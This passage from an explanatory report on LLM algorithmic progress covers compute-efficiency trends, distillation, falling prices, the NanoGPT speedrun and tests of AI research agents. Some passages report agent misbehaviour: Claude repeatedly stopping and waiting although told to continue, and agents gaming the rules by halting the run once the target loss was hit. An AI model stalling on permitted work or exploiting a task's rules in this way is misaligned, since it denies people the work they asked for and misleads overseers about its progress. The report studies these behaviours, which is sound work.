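| 30 | 31 | 5 | 9 months | 17× | 14 to 26 | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 8 months | 26× | 21 to 9,500 | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 8 months | 17× | 9 to 17,000 | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 7 months | 30,000× | 3,300 to 210,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 1 month | 2.1× | | 0 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 2 months | 11× | | 0 |
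| 60 | 3 | 2 | 2 months | 5.7× | | 0 |

The median of these slopes is 1.21 powers of ten a year, or a factor of 16. Scher also calculated a weighted average, giving each level the subjective weight shown in the last column. This came to 1.76 powers of ten a year, or a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60. When he changed which compute estimates he accepted, the result mostly stayed between 10 and 100 times a year.

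After also considering earlier studies, Scher estimated a rate of about 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, scored 65.9 after 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher used his estimate to predict that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable but made a similar prediction of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirteenth of what DeepSeek's model used.

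### What a single model does to a line

The steepest line, for a score of 45, starts with Grok 3, which xAI released on 17 February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reached that score with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Scher points out that training had not become ten times more efficient in a week. The line also covers less than seven months, during which compute falls about 330-fold. Extrapolating that rate to a full year gives a 30,000-fold fall.

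This level has 12% of the weight in Scher's average but contributes 30% of the total. Without it, the weighted rate would be a factor of about 25 a year instead of 57.

The critic argued that the results mainly reflected Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly compensated for inefficient recipes with enormous compute. He wanted one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. Scher reran the analysis without either model and got a weighted rate of 44 and an unchanged median of 16. He also noted that the lines at 30, 35 and 40 include neither model and still give rates of 17 to 26 times a year. The critic accepted that his claim was wrong but still preferred the median.

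That defence is weaker than it looks at levels 35 and 40. Both lines start on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, four weeks before the release of Grok 3. Removing one model can raise the rate at these levels to many thousands, probably because Grok 3 then becomes the starting point. So a level's rate can depend on which of two companies released its model first.

Grok 4 has an even larger effect. Without it, the line at 60 contains only two models, released 55 days apart. The later one took about 23% less compute, which is equivalent to a gain of 5.7 times per year. Adding Grok 4 raises the gain to 145 million times per year. Scher left Grok 4 out of his main analysis, which excludes less certain compute estimates, and he gave this level no weight in any case.

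The longest lines, at 5, 15 and 20, each cover more than two years and give steadier rates, from 9 to 16 times a year. GPT-4 is the first model in the data at every level up to 20. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier and scores 8.3, but Scher had no compute estimate for it, so the line at 5 starts with a model that is far stronger, and took far more compute to train, than necessary. Scher thinks GPT-4 may have been the first model to reach 15 and was probably the first to reach 20. The rate at 20, 8.6 times a year, is probably the most trustworthy in the table, because GPT-4's score of 21.5 is only just above that level and the line has the most models.

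Closed models cause a similar problem later on, because their developers rarely disclose training compute. Scher gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly took less compute. Including it would make that line less steep. The critic expects the missing models to have the opposite effect overall, which could happen if some were efficient enough to set new lows for training compute.

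Errors in the compute estimates push up the measured rate of improvement. If a model's compute is greatly underestimated, the model appears to set a new record and the trend line shifts to match, whereas a large overestimate usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis found that efficiency improved about 200-fold a year, partly because of two such underestimates.

### Better models or better test results

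A model's score can also overstate its ability. The critic thinks later models are more likely to have been tuned for benchmarks or trained on text that contains the questions. The index also favours recent models because many of its tasks involve using software tools, which hardly any developer trained models to do in 2023. For some older models, Artificial Analysis published only estimated scores, without clearly explaining how it produced them.

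Scher accepts these limitations but is less concerned about judging old models by new tests, since people now want models for the newer tasks. He also repeated the analysis using data from July 2024 onwards, when most scores came from actual tests. The median rate was 17 times a year and the weighted average was 71 times, so unreliable early scores don't explain the high rates.

Scher and the critic disagreed more about reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting. If a developer saves training compute by having the model do more work on every question, his analysis therefore counts the whole saving as efficiency. Scher compares this with the arrival of the Transformer, which everyone counts as algorithmic progress. He adds that running a model is usually cheap for the tasks that worry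 him. In one study, language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that running costs do matter for most economically useful work. Scher's choice is legitimate under the definition of training efficiency used here, but it makes old and new models hard to compare at equal total cost.

Comparing two models from the same developer avoids some of these problems. By Scher's estimate, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including an allowance for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, took 7.8 × 10²³, or one-eleventh as much. It came out seven and a half months later and did better on most tests. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 47 per year.

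The reasoning version of Qwen3 was well ahead, but the two base models were roughly equal, so longer answers alone don't explain the elevenfold saving. However, Scher chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time, and the figure excludes the compute Alibaba used to generate synthetic training text.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Researchers can measure catch-up from release dates, scores and compute estimates alone. Frontier progress is how fast better training recipes would improve the best models, given some assumption about how quickly compute grows. Measuring it requires knowing how well an old recipe would have performed with far more compute than anyone used with it. Nobody trains that model, so researchers have to extrapolate from small ones.

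Once one company reaches a level of ability, others know that it is possible and often learn how to reach it. They can also train on the leading model's outputs, either by imitating its answers or by having it write explanations and exercises. These outputs are easier to learn from than ordinary web pages because they set out the leading model's reasoning clearly and omit most of what the new model doesn't need. Llama 4 Maverick benefited from Behemoth in a similar way.

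Suppose the best model in the world took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a developer matches it with 10²⁴ FLOP by training a student on its outputs. By the usual definition, the new recipe is 100 times as efficient, but the gain doesn't hold at larger scales. Spending 10²⁶ FLOP on the same recipe would not produce a model equivalent to one that took 10²⁸ with the old recipe. The student learns to produce what the teacher would have produced, so its ability rises steeply with compute and then levels off at about the teacher's.

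A model trained on synthetic text can outperform its teacher if the text contains better answers than the teacher usually gives. A developer might let the teacher think for a long time, or attempt each problem a hundred times, and keep only the solutions that pass a check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists, as one form of distillation, training a model to achieve with little thinking what an existing model achieved with much more. The improvement comes from the extra thinking and checking, which require additional compute, and imitation only transfers it to the new model.

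Scher counts all of this as catch-up progress, along with any research and engineering that existing models do. A high rate therefore can't show that AI has taken over research, because a student model can learn from a teacher model that has never designed an experiment.

Developers also need access to existing models to get help from them. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. If companies keep their best models to themselves, others may catch up more slowly even if training methods improve at the same pace.

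Catch-up may not always be faster. Scher notes that extra compute may bring sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, though he is unsure how strongly this applies to practical tasks. If returns do diminish sharply, matching a better recipe's results with extra compute alone would take an enormous amount of it, so the recipe's measured efficiency gain would be correspondingly large.

### An old model and a new one at equal compute

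Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives a much lower rate. OpenAI released the two models just over five years apart, so Epoch AI's estimate of 2 to 5 times a year compounds to a total gain of about 36 to 4,100 times. Scher's median rate of 16 times a year would compound to more than a million times.

Timing could explain part of the difference, because Scher's data start in March 2023. But if efficiency had improved 16-fold a year since then, it must have improved less than twofold a year before then to keep the total gain within 4,100-fold. The choice of models probably matters too. Scher picks the model that used the least compute at each score, while gpt-oss-20b is a good model that happens to match GPT-3's compute. This comparison also relies on a single benchmark, MMLU, and one commenter on Scher's post suspected that OpenAI had distilled gpt-oss-20b from another model. If so, the estimate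 of progress without distillation would be even lower.

Reasoning training explains some of the speed of recent progress. Anson Ho and Arden Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, August 2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on two mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a test of PhD-level science. They call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. They attribute about half of the benefit to the training itself, which still helps when the model answers without a long chain of reasoning.

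A one-time tenfold gain can be mistaken for a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. Such a gain amounts to a factor of 2.7 a year when spread over the 28 months of Scher's line at 20. If that line contains the whole gain, everything else contributed a factor of only about 3.2 a year. The correction is probably smaller, because the index includes tests on which reasoning helps less. The same gain raises the yearly rate much more on lines that cover less than a year.

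### Falling prices

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, since every company publishes them. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that the price per token for models that reach a fixed score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. The price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. These figures can overstate how much the price of an answer fell, because newer models often use many more tokens for each answer.

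Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated the price of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token available at each date between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science test, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics.

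Some of this fall came from competition. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the chips. For those models alone, prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both tests. Gundlach and colleagues divided this by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, which left a factor of about 3.2 a year for better software and training. When they included every open model, not just the best-value ones, the remaining gain on the science test disappeared. The threefold figure therefore describes the best-value models rather than the typical one.

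Prices have continued to fall quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026) estimates a fall of 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

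The price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. Similarly, Scher's short lines may be steep because the first model to reach a level is often inefficient. In either case, compounding the early rate over several years would greatly exaggerate the total gain.

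Customers pay for running a model, so its price can fall even if training efficiency does not improve. A developer can lower the price by overtraining a smaller model, which takes more training compute to reach the same ability. With the overtrained 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, the price could fall fourfold without any improvement in the recipe.

Distillation also makes models cheaper to run, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that it explains most of the threefold yearly gain reported in *The Price of Progress*. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that companies distil from them, which can then reach scores that used to require a much bigger model. The price of running a small model doesn't include the compute used to train the large model it was distilled from. Companies may also cut prices by accepting lower profits or selling at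 a loss.

A model that takes less compute to train can cost more to run. Alibaba trained the newer of the two Qwen models with an eleventh of the compute it used for the older one. But with reasoning turned on, the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

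## The NanoGPT speedrun, with human and AI contestants

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train one small model as fast as possible. Each record comes with its code, a description of the change and the name of whoever submitted it. Anyone can therefore look up who found each improvement, which isn't possible with prices or benchmark scores alone. Since late 2025, some of the submitters have been AI systems.

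### The contest

In the main track, contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss on held-out text reaches 3.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of 3.8% for the correct next token. All the text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimizer, the settings and the low-level code, but not the chips, the text or the target.

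The starting point was llm.c, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2024 to reproduce GPT-2. It took 45 minutes.

| Date | Training time | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19× |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31× |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | 35× |
| October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
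| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400× |

The times up to autumn 2025 come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which also reports that the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of that year. The March 2026 time comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The last two times come from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). Most of the 2025 records listed in that paper cut the time by less than 3%.

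### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026 a METR researcher, with help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, classified all 77 records up to March. The records came from 36 contributors and together made training 31 times faster. The table shows how much of that speedup came from borrowed ideas and how much from new ones. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the speedups from individual records multiply.

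| Origin | Meaning | Speedup | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× | 55% | Flash Attention 3, a library for computing attention faster |
| Adapted | Existing work, substantially modified | 3.0× | 32% | Skip connections in the pattern of U-net, an older network design |
| Invented | Core idea originated in the contest | 1.6× | 14% | The Muon optimizer |

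Contestants spent most of 2024 catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the Muon optimizer, compared with a third of the later records.

METR also rated how non-obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a speedup of about 21x, and deeper ideas multiplied that by only 1.5 to reach the total of 31x. One of the largest single gains, 30%, came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library. The library is sophisticated, but adopting it took little insight. An AI agent with no ability to invent new methods could in principle have found a large part of the speedup by reading papers and trying things.

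In practice AI agents found very little of it. Four of the 77 records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credit an AI system:

- Hiverge improved the way the eight chips share the work and adjusted the gates on the network's skip connections. By Brunborg's list, this cut the time by 1.2%.
- Locus, from the company Intology, merged several steps of the loss calculation into one.
- Aster made better use of the chips' memory.
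- Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the minimum learning rate and began training on short passages. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR rated none of the four AI records as deep, but they resemble a random sample of recent human records. An average record from this period cut training time by about 1.3%. If the AI records were also average, together they made training about 5% faster, which is less than 2% of the 31-fold speedup on a logarithmic scale.

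Even that small share may not fairly measure what the AI systems did. Each of the four records also credits a person, and nobody has disclosed how closely people directed the work, how much compute it took or how many attempts failed. The public history includes only ideas that worked, whether they came from people or AI systems.

Contamination is a bigger problem for anyone rerunning the contest with AI agents, because the old records are public and a model may have seen them during training. In a July 2026 study, METR (2026) started agents from record 12, a five-minute recipe from November 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that a person had introduced two records later. GPT-5.5 cited nothing but made changes very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24. Starting an agent from the newest record avoids this problem, but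 the agent can still draw on whatever else about training methods was in its training data.

### 6.5 times a year or 1.6

A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5 times a year (31^(12/22)). Gundlach uses the same contest but puts algorithmic progress at 1.61 times a year. The total gain is almost the same, but Gundlach spreads it over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, because contestants started in 2024 with what was essentially a 2019 model. That gain is about 30 times (1.61⁷ is 28).

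The longer period is clearly right for the imported ideas, because researchers developed them over those years and contestants only collected them. It is less suitable for the inventions, which contributed a factor of 1.6 in 22 months, or about 1.3 a year. But counting only inventions is too strict, since people also published useful work elsewhere during the contest. Another way to leave out the catching up is to start at record 19, in January 2025. Training time fell by 57% between then and April 2026, or about twofold a year.

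So small-scale training recipes have probably improved by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year. The rate of 6.5 mostly measures how fast a motivated group can apply five years of other people's research, which is again catch-up progress, but without distillation.

According to METR, similar calculations by Gundlach and Whitfill show FLOP efficiency improving by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Whitfill also estimates that training GPT-2 on fixed hardware became 707 times faster in total, or about 2.6 times faster each year. The 2.6 figure also includes gains in how many operations the chips complete per second, for example from 16-bit arithmetic.

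The contest measures time, while training efficiency is about operations. Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Faster processing contributed only a factor of about 1.1 over the whole contest, probably because llm.c already used the chips well. Better use of the chips may have contributed more before 2024. The largest GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Chips had become 10 times cheaper per operation and the new recipe needed a third of the operations, which leaves a factor of roughly 2.5 for better use of the chips. These inputs are rough, so the actual gain could be close to nothing.

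### What the contest leaves out

Contestants can't change the training text, so the contest measures almost none of the gain from better data, which may be the largest source of recent progress. Gundlach roughly estimates that gain from Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. OpenAI probably trained the small GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, and Karpathy matched its score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, with fewer than 10 billion. Including this factor of 10 raises the estimated total gain since 2019 from 30-fold to 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

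Gundlach attributes only part of the factor to better text. OpenAI also repeated the same text many times and trained the small model for far longer than was efficient. He suspects that quality alone was worth a factor of 2 to 4 when the amount of text is held equal. The educational web pages that Karpathy used may also happen to suit HellaSwag.

The other gap is scale. Eight H100s running at the speed Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3.1 405B can perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations in 86 seconds. Training LLaMA 65B took about two million times as many. Some of the speedrun's tricks work only at its own size, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that certain changes are unlikely to scale. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Gundlach finds similar gains on the contest's second track, which uses a model with 350 million parameters, and at 1.5 billion parameters, though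 the gains are slightly larger for the smallest model. All these models are still tiny compared with commercial ones.

Karpathy says that many of the latest improvements to nanochat, his low-cost equivalent of GPT-2, started in the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Muon has travelled furthest. It first appeared in record 3, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Most optimizers adjust each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It starts with a matrix G, a running average of the recent changes that would have lowered the loss. Any such matrix can be broken down as

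G = UΣVᵀ,

where the numbers on the diagonal of Σ, the singular values, measure how strongly G pushes in each of several independent directions. Usually a few directions dominate. Muon replaces G with something close to UVᵀ, in which every singular value is about 1, so the weak directions get as large an update as the strong ones.

Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. Muon instead shrinks G until no singular value exceeds 1 and then repeats a short series of matrix multiplications, called a Newton–Schulz iteration:

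X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.

Each pass turns a singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵. With a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one pass and 0.999 after two. One that starts at 0.1 needs five passes to get close to 1. The extra work is matrix multiplication, which AI chips do best, so it takes little time.

Muon, which humans found in 2024, is a good example of an idea from a small contest that mattered for large models. It is the only one of the 77 records that METR calls a breakthrough in its note.

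### The first tests of AI agents

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from June 2025, tested whether agents could reproduce improvements people had already made. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code for one record and had to match the speed of the next. Some versions included hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a description like that in a research paper. The models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, struggled to reproduce the human gains. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline for measuring agents' progress since then.

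By early 2026, AI agents were also finding improvements. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, agents working on training code produced speedups in nanochat. According to a post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), a system from the company Recursive lowered the main speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026. This 3% gain was more than twice the average improvement per record.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents' work in much more detail. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research, used a different track of the contest, in which the model and the text are fixed. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the initial parameter values and settings such as the learning rate. They try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, however long each step takes.

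For two weeks in spring 2026, two agents worked on this problem using the company's idle chips. One was Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and the other was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. They did about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 H200 hours. Claude got down to 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990, and Codex got down to 2,950.

How the agents reached that result matters more than the margin. Working separately from the start, Claude reached 3,100 steps and Codex 3,296. Prime Intellect then required every idea to be new, and none of the agents' many proposals improved on the baseline. They made their last large gain, from about 3,040 steps to 2,930, after human contestants published new variants of Muon, which both agents built into their recipes. Claude found one of these variants only because it had stopped working and, when someone restarted it, looked at the latest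 submissions.

Both agents also had weaknesses as researchers. When testing a new optimizer, they didn't always adjust the learning rate to suit it, so they rejected ideas that might have worked. Prime Intellect gives the example of SOAP, an optimizer that was abandoned in the first round, although both final recipes used a form of it. The agents also kept adding components and seldom checked whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove parts and retune the rest, the recipe improved by about 20 steps. Although its instructions told it to continue, Claude repeatedly declared the search exhausted and waited for further instructions. It spent about 22 hours waiting in the first round alone. Codex never stopped, but it sometimes spent hours varying the same few settings.

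People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or steer an agent away from a method it kept returning to. The project therefore set its record under human supervision, by recombining human ideas. Even so, a 2% gain from idle chips would be useful to a company.

Intology's NanoGPT-Bench tested agents without outside help. They had about 2.7 days on a server with eight H100s and no internet connection, and recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months. The agents were at a disadvantage because they had days rather than months, but the human contestants were mostly hobbyists working part-time on one or two chips.

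### What $10,000 of agent time bought

METR's July 2026 study compared costs, which is fairer than comparing calendar time. It first estimated the cost of human progress. In interviews, two leading contestants with 25 records between them described the work behind six of those records. The six took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, which is about 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from its code, scaled these estimates up to match the interviews, and settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

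The cost of a 1% improvement barely changed as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR had expected it to rise as the easy ideas ran out. One contestant said that ideas had become harder to find, but that better tools and intuition had made up for it.

METR then had six AI models try to improve on record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds. None showed any knowledge of later records. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including rent for 32 H100s. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran the models' claimed improvements at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 had a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. By METR's figure for what human improvements cost, $10,000 would buy a 4% gain.

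The agents do better on small budgets, because they find their few good ideas early and then slow down. METR summarises this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain takes $1,000 of human work, the horizons shrink to $120 and $160, and if it takes $10,000, they grow to $14,400 and $9,400. All of them are far below the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people had put into the contest by April 2026.

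One of the speedrun's maintainers reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. The acceptable changes accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which the agent found by timing the training steps. The rejected changes included stopping the run as soon as the loss reached the target, which exploits the rules more than it improves training. The maintainer described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" and unlikely to help other models.

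Two features of the test put the agents at a disadvantage. First, their costs include experiments, which took 70 to 90% of the money in most runs, while the human price excludes chips. Each of the two human contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and METR thinks its own setup encouraged the agents to waste money. Second, record 78 already contained the work of earlier AI systems, which may have used up some of the improvements that agents find most easily. METR also tested agents working alone. A person using an agent might do better than either, but the study does not measure this.

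### 153 runs without the internet

In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated its optimizer experiment on a larger scale, with newer models and far less help. Its paper, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs by 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 chips, a training script, a rulebook and one instruction, to reach the target loss in the fewest steps and never stop or ask for input. It knew that a better method existed, but had to find it itself, without internet access.

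The starting recipe took 3,290 steps. The best human submission, which the contest had not yet accepted, took 2,600. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points (seeds) and get an average loss below 3.27859. That threshold is far enough below 3.28 that the chance of passing by luck is about one in a thousand. These figures imply that the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds, so a single run can't reliably detect a small improvement.

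The results below come from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued the most promising one. The efficiency gain is 3,290 divided by the final number of steps.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Gap to human record closed | Efficiency gain | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
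| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 1.21× | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 1.13× | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (best setup) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 1.12× | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 1.09× | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 1.08× | 6.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,200 | 3,150 | 20% | 1.04× | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.02× | 1.1 |
| Human record | | 2,600 | 100% | 1.27× | |

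Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the 3,290-step baseline and the 2,600-step human record. This was only a 1.2-fold gain, but it makes up a large share of the gap because the whole human improvement on this track was only 1.27-fold. The share might be slightly higher under equal rules. Prime Intellect's stricter test added 40 steps to the baseline, and if it also added 40 to the human record, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

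The 1.2-fold gain is in steps, and it equals the gain in training compute only if every step uses the same amount of compute. Under the usual 6ND estimate it does, since every step processes the same amount of text. But the estimate leaves out the optimizer's own calculations, which this track doesn't limit, so some of the saving may disappear when runs are compared by time.

Part of Fable 5's lead also comes from running for longer. It saved 280 steps in the first day and took nearly eight more days to save another 284. By then it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5. The order of the two is uncertain because two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps after a day, but both led the other models whether Prime Intellect compared them by time, experiments or tokens. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are easier to compare because each ran for about three days with the same software, and Opus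 5 finished 98 steps lower.

All the scores are the best of several attempts, so a typical run would do worse. The work wasn't very expensive. Fable 5's winning run used about 1,670 hours of chip time, which would cost about $5,700 at the 2024 H100 rental price Gundlach quotes, $3.44 an hour, plus the cost of the 800 million tokens the model processed. H200s usually cost more to rent.

The models mostly had the same ideas. They modified the way Muon rescales its updates, kept the learning rate high for longer and averaged the parameters near the end of training. Strong models differed from weak ones in how they handled experiments.

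Weak models dropped an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. xAI's Grok 4.5 twice gave up on row normalization, a useful method, because of bugs in its own code. Weak models also discarded gains that were too small to pass the test alone but might have passed if combined.

The stronger models reran borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when it seemed worthwhile. After each improvement, they removed the recipe's components one at a time and dropped any that no longer helped, which the agents in the spring had rarely done. They also retried changes that had failed before, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 set a new best by retuning a setting it had already tried. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes, it tested pairs of changes that each made the recipe worse alone but improved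 it together.

The agents also understood noise well. The rulebook's figure for the random variation between training runs was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 agent runs the agent measured the variation itself. In 42 runs the agent also noticed that the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results, because the chips' arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knew about it could compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences for the same money.

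Some agents answered questions without training a model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, noticed that the usual constants in Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration leave the singular values between 0.68 and 1.13. It wrote a small program to search for better constants and found a set that brought the singular values to within 0.001 of 1. It then trained a model with the new constants, got a slightly higher loss (3.28895 instead of 3.28684), and gave up the idea. The difference is only about one and a half times the variation between seeds, so the new constants may not be worse, but they evidently didn't help much, and testing them took little compute.

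No run produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled published work. Prime Intellect cannot tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest, where tuning reliably helps and a new idea usually fails at first. The company found that agents were slightly more creative without access to papers.

Models without internet access can still use what they memorised in training. Their training cutoffs differ, so a newer model may have been trained on work that an older one was not, perhaps even records from this track. That could explain some of the difference between old and new models, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the agents' logs show differences in how they tested the same ideas.

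Comparing these runs with the spring experiment also shows how much the earlier agents relied on people. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps when it could copy human submissions and another agent's work, but only 3,234 when it worked alone. It had far less time alone, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But Fable 5 went well below the spring record without copying anything during the run, which no model had done a few months earlier.

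### A sixfold gain from one idea

The main speedrun record has since fallen from 77.34 seconds in June 2026 to 39.9 by October, and then Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds with a single idea. That idea made the run 6.0 times faster, a larger speedup than all the other improvements since the start of 2025 combined.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Counting which token usually follows each run gives a crude prediction of the next token without any neural network. Brunborg's method looks up predictions like these and supplies them to the model, so the model has less to learn from scratch. Record 62 had already used pairs of tokens in a related way.

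The 6.7-second record counts as a gain in training efficiency only in a loose sense. Lookups should help a model trained on trillions of tokens far less than they help a small model trained for a few seconds, because the first model has already learned which words tend to follow which. Adding this factor of six to any estimate of algorithmic progress would be a mistake without a test on larger models.

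It is still relevant to how AI agents compare with people, because the record came from someone changing the information the model receives, after two years in which most contestants had refined the same basic recipe. By then, agents had used tens of thousands of chip-hours on the speedrun's tracks, and the largest gain in any of the outside tests was Fable 5's factor of 1.2. Brunborg may well have used AI to write the code, as most programmers now do, and an agent may yet find an equally large improvement. Until one does, the speedrun supports the view that in 2026 the best models can run a long series of careful experiments on known ideas, but the big improvements still come from people.

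## Claude Mythos Preview and the question of who caused the jump

Unlike the speedrun's organisers, AI companies do not publish who found each improvement, so when a company's models start to improve faster, outsiders cannot tell whether people or AI systems were responsible. Anthropic has made the clearest public attempt to answer this about its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks dated 7 April, describes a jump above the company's earlier trend and credits it to human researchers. Seven months later, however, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the company's recent speed-up.

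Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work.

### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic needed to know the cause because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for automated research. Under the April version, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one.

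Only acceleration caused by AI counts, since more staff or compute can also raise the pace. Anthropic uses the overall pace mainly to rule out such acceleration, reasoning that if progress has not sped up at all, AI cannot be speeding it up. But if improvements are getting harder to find, help from AI could make up for the difficulty and leave the pace unchanged.

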